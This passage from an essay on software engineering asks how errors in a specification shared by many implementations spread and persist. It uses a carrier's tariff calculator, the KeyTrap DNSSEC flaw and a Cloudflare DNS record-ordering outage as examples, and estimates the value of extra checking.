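If q is 20 percent, that comes to about 4.5 implementations. If q is 1 percent, it comes to 9.6, and there is a 90 percent chance that nobody has noticed the error after all ten. At the earlier figure of 23 days per implementation, corrections and refunds take about 103 days in the first case and 220 in the second.

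Sharing a specification doesn't necessarily increase the average number of faulty implementations. If ten separately written calculators each have a 10 percent chance of getting the surcharge wrong, one of them will be wrong on average. If a shared specification has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong and nobody notices, the average is also one, because there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten are wrong. But separate calculators would probably give different results for a 30-kilogram parcel, which would alert the carrier to the error. The carrier would get no such warning if all ten calculators made the same mistake.

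The value of q depends on who would notice the error. Somebody has to compare a price with the contract, because generating another calculator and proving that it conforms to the specification doesn't test the rule itself. Customers who pay too little for a 30-kilogram parcel are unlikely to complain, but they would report an overcharge much sooner.

An error in a specification can last for decades even when the specification is very widely used. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. To keep lookups working when some keys are wrong or out of date, the DNSSEC standard required the checking software to go on trying other keys. An attacker could exploit this by sending a hundred keys and a hundred signatures that don't match, which could force 10,000 checks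 and keep the software too busy to answer other lookups.

According to APNIC's *KeyTrap algorithmic complexity attacks exploit fundamental design flaw in DNSSEC* (2024), the researchers who discovered this attack, KeyTrap, confirmed that all major DNS implementations followed the flawed requirements. SIDN's *Until recently, all DNS software and services were apparently vulnerable* reports that the flaw was 25 years old. The researchers then worked with software vendors and large service providers for several months before they could safely publish the attack. The carrier could act faster because it owns all its calculators. When many organizations implement a public standard, each still has to repair its own program after the text is corrected.

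### Users who rely on what nobody specified

Users' programs can also stop working when the specification is right and a new implementation conforms to it. Neuteboom's *What came first* describes how this happened at Cloudflare, which runs a popular DNS service. A DNS answer may contain an alias as well as an address. For example, it may list www.example.com as another name for cdn.example.com, followed by the address of cdn.example.com. Cloudflare's software used to put the alias first. In January 2026 the company released a change, meant to save memory, that sometimes put the alias last.

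The answer contained the same information in either order, but a standard Linux library read the list only once, from top to bottom. It reached the address of cdn.example.com before the entry identifying that as the name it needed, so it skipped the address and reported that there was none. Three models of Cisco network switches restarted repeatedly. Cloudflare finished undoing the change less than two hours after declaring an incident.

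The 1987 DNS standard says that aliases "possibly preface" the answer, which Neuteboom doesn't read as requiring them to come first. The new code had spent four weeks in Cloudflare's testing environment, but no test checked the order because nobody there considered it significant.

Abley and Neuteboom (2026), in *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections*, have since proposed making the old order compulsory. Abley had circulated a draft on the subject in 2015, but it expired. A change that looked like a pure optimization has therefore led to a proposed change in the specification, which would count toward the specification change rate.

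The developers of the same Linux library had caused a similar problem themselves when they replaced a sorting routine with one that no longer kept equal items in their original order. The C standard doesn't require a sort to preserve that order, but several programs depended on it, and Zanella (2023), in *[PATCH] stdlib*, proposed restoring the old method.

Cloudflare changed only a few lines, but regenerating a whole program could change many unspecified details at once, and the proof would succeed each time. The carrier's accounting software might assume that the first line of every price breakdown is the basic charge, although the tariff doesn't specify the order. If a hostile contractor like the one in Chlipala's thought experiment had shuffled the lines from the start, nobody could have come to rely on their order. Without such shuffling, the carrier has to find out what its users depend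 on, and either add it to the specification or warn them before it changes.

### How much checking a shared specification deserves

Each further implementation adds to the cost of an undiscovered error, so it also adds to the value of finding the error beforehand. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one serious error remains after the first audit, and that a further ten-day check would find it half the time. If the error costs 23 days per implementation and nobody would otherwise notice it, the check saves on average

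0.2 × 0.5 × 23 × n = 2.3 × n days

The check adds 10 days to the carrier's specification, bringing it from 100 days to 110. With four implementations it saves 9.2 days, so it isn't quite worth doing, but with ten it saves 23. In the case with few revisions, the carrier still breaks even at the fourth implementation when the check is included.

If ordinary use has a 20 percent chance of revealing the error in each implementation, the check saves only about 10 days over ten implementations, barely more than the time it takes. The carrier should therefore check mainly for errors that use is unlikely to reveal, such as undercharges and mistakes in the rules for rare parcels.

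A second person reading the same text may overlook the same error. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project whose developers wrote two independent formal specifications and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote the programs. If the carrier had two people write the tariff separately from the contracts, a prover could search for a parcel that the two versions price differently and would find the one weighing exactly 30 kilograms. In another experiment, one person wrote all the specifications in three languages, so only the notation was independent. AI systems could write a second version quickly, but a model that drafted both versions from the contracts might misread the same clause twice.
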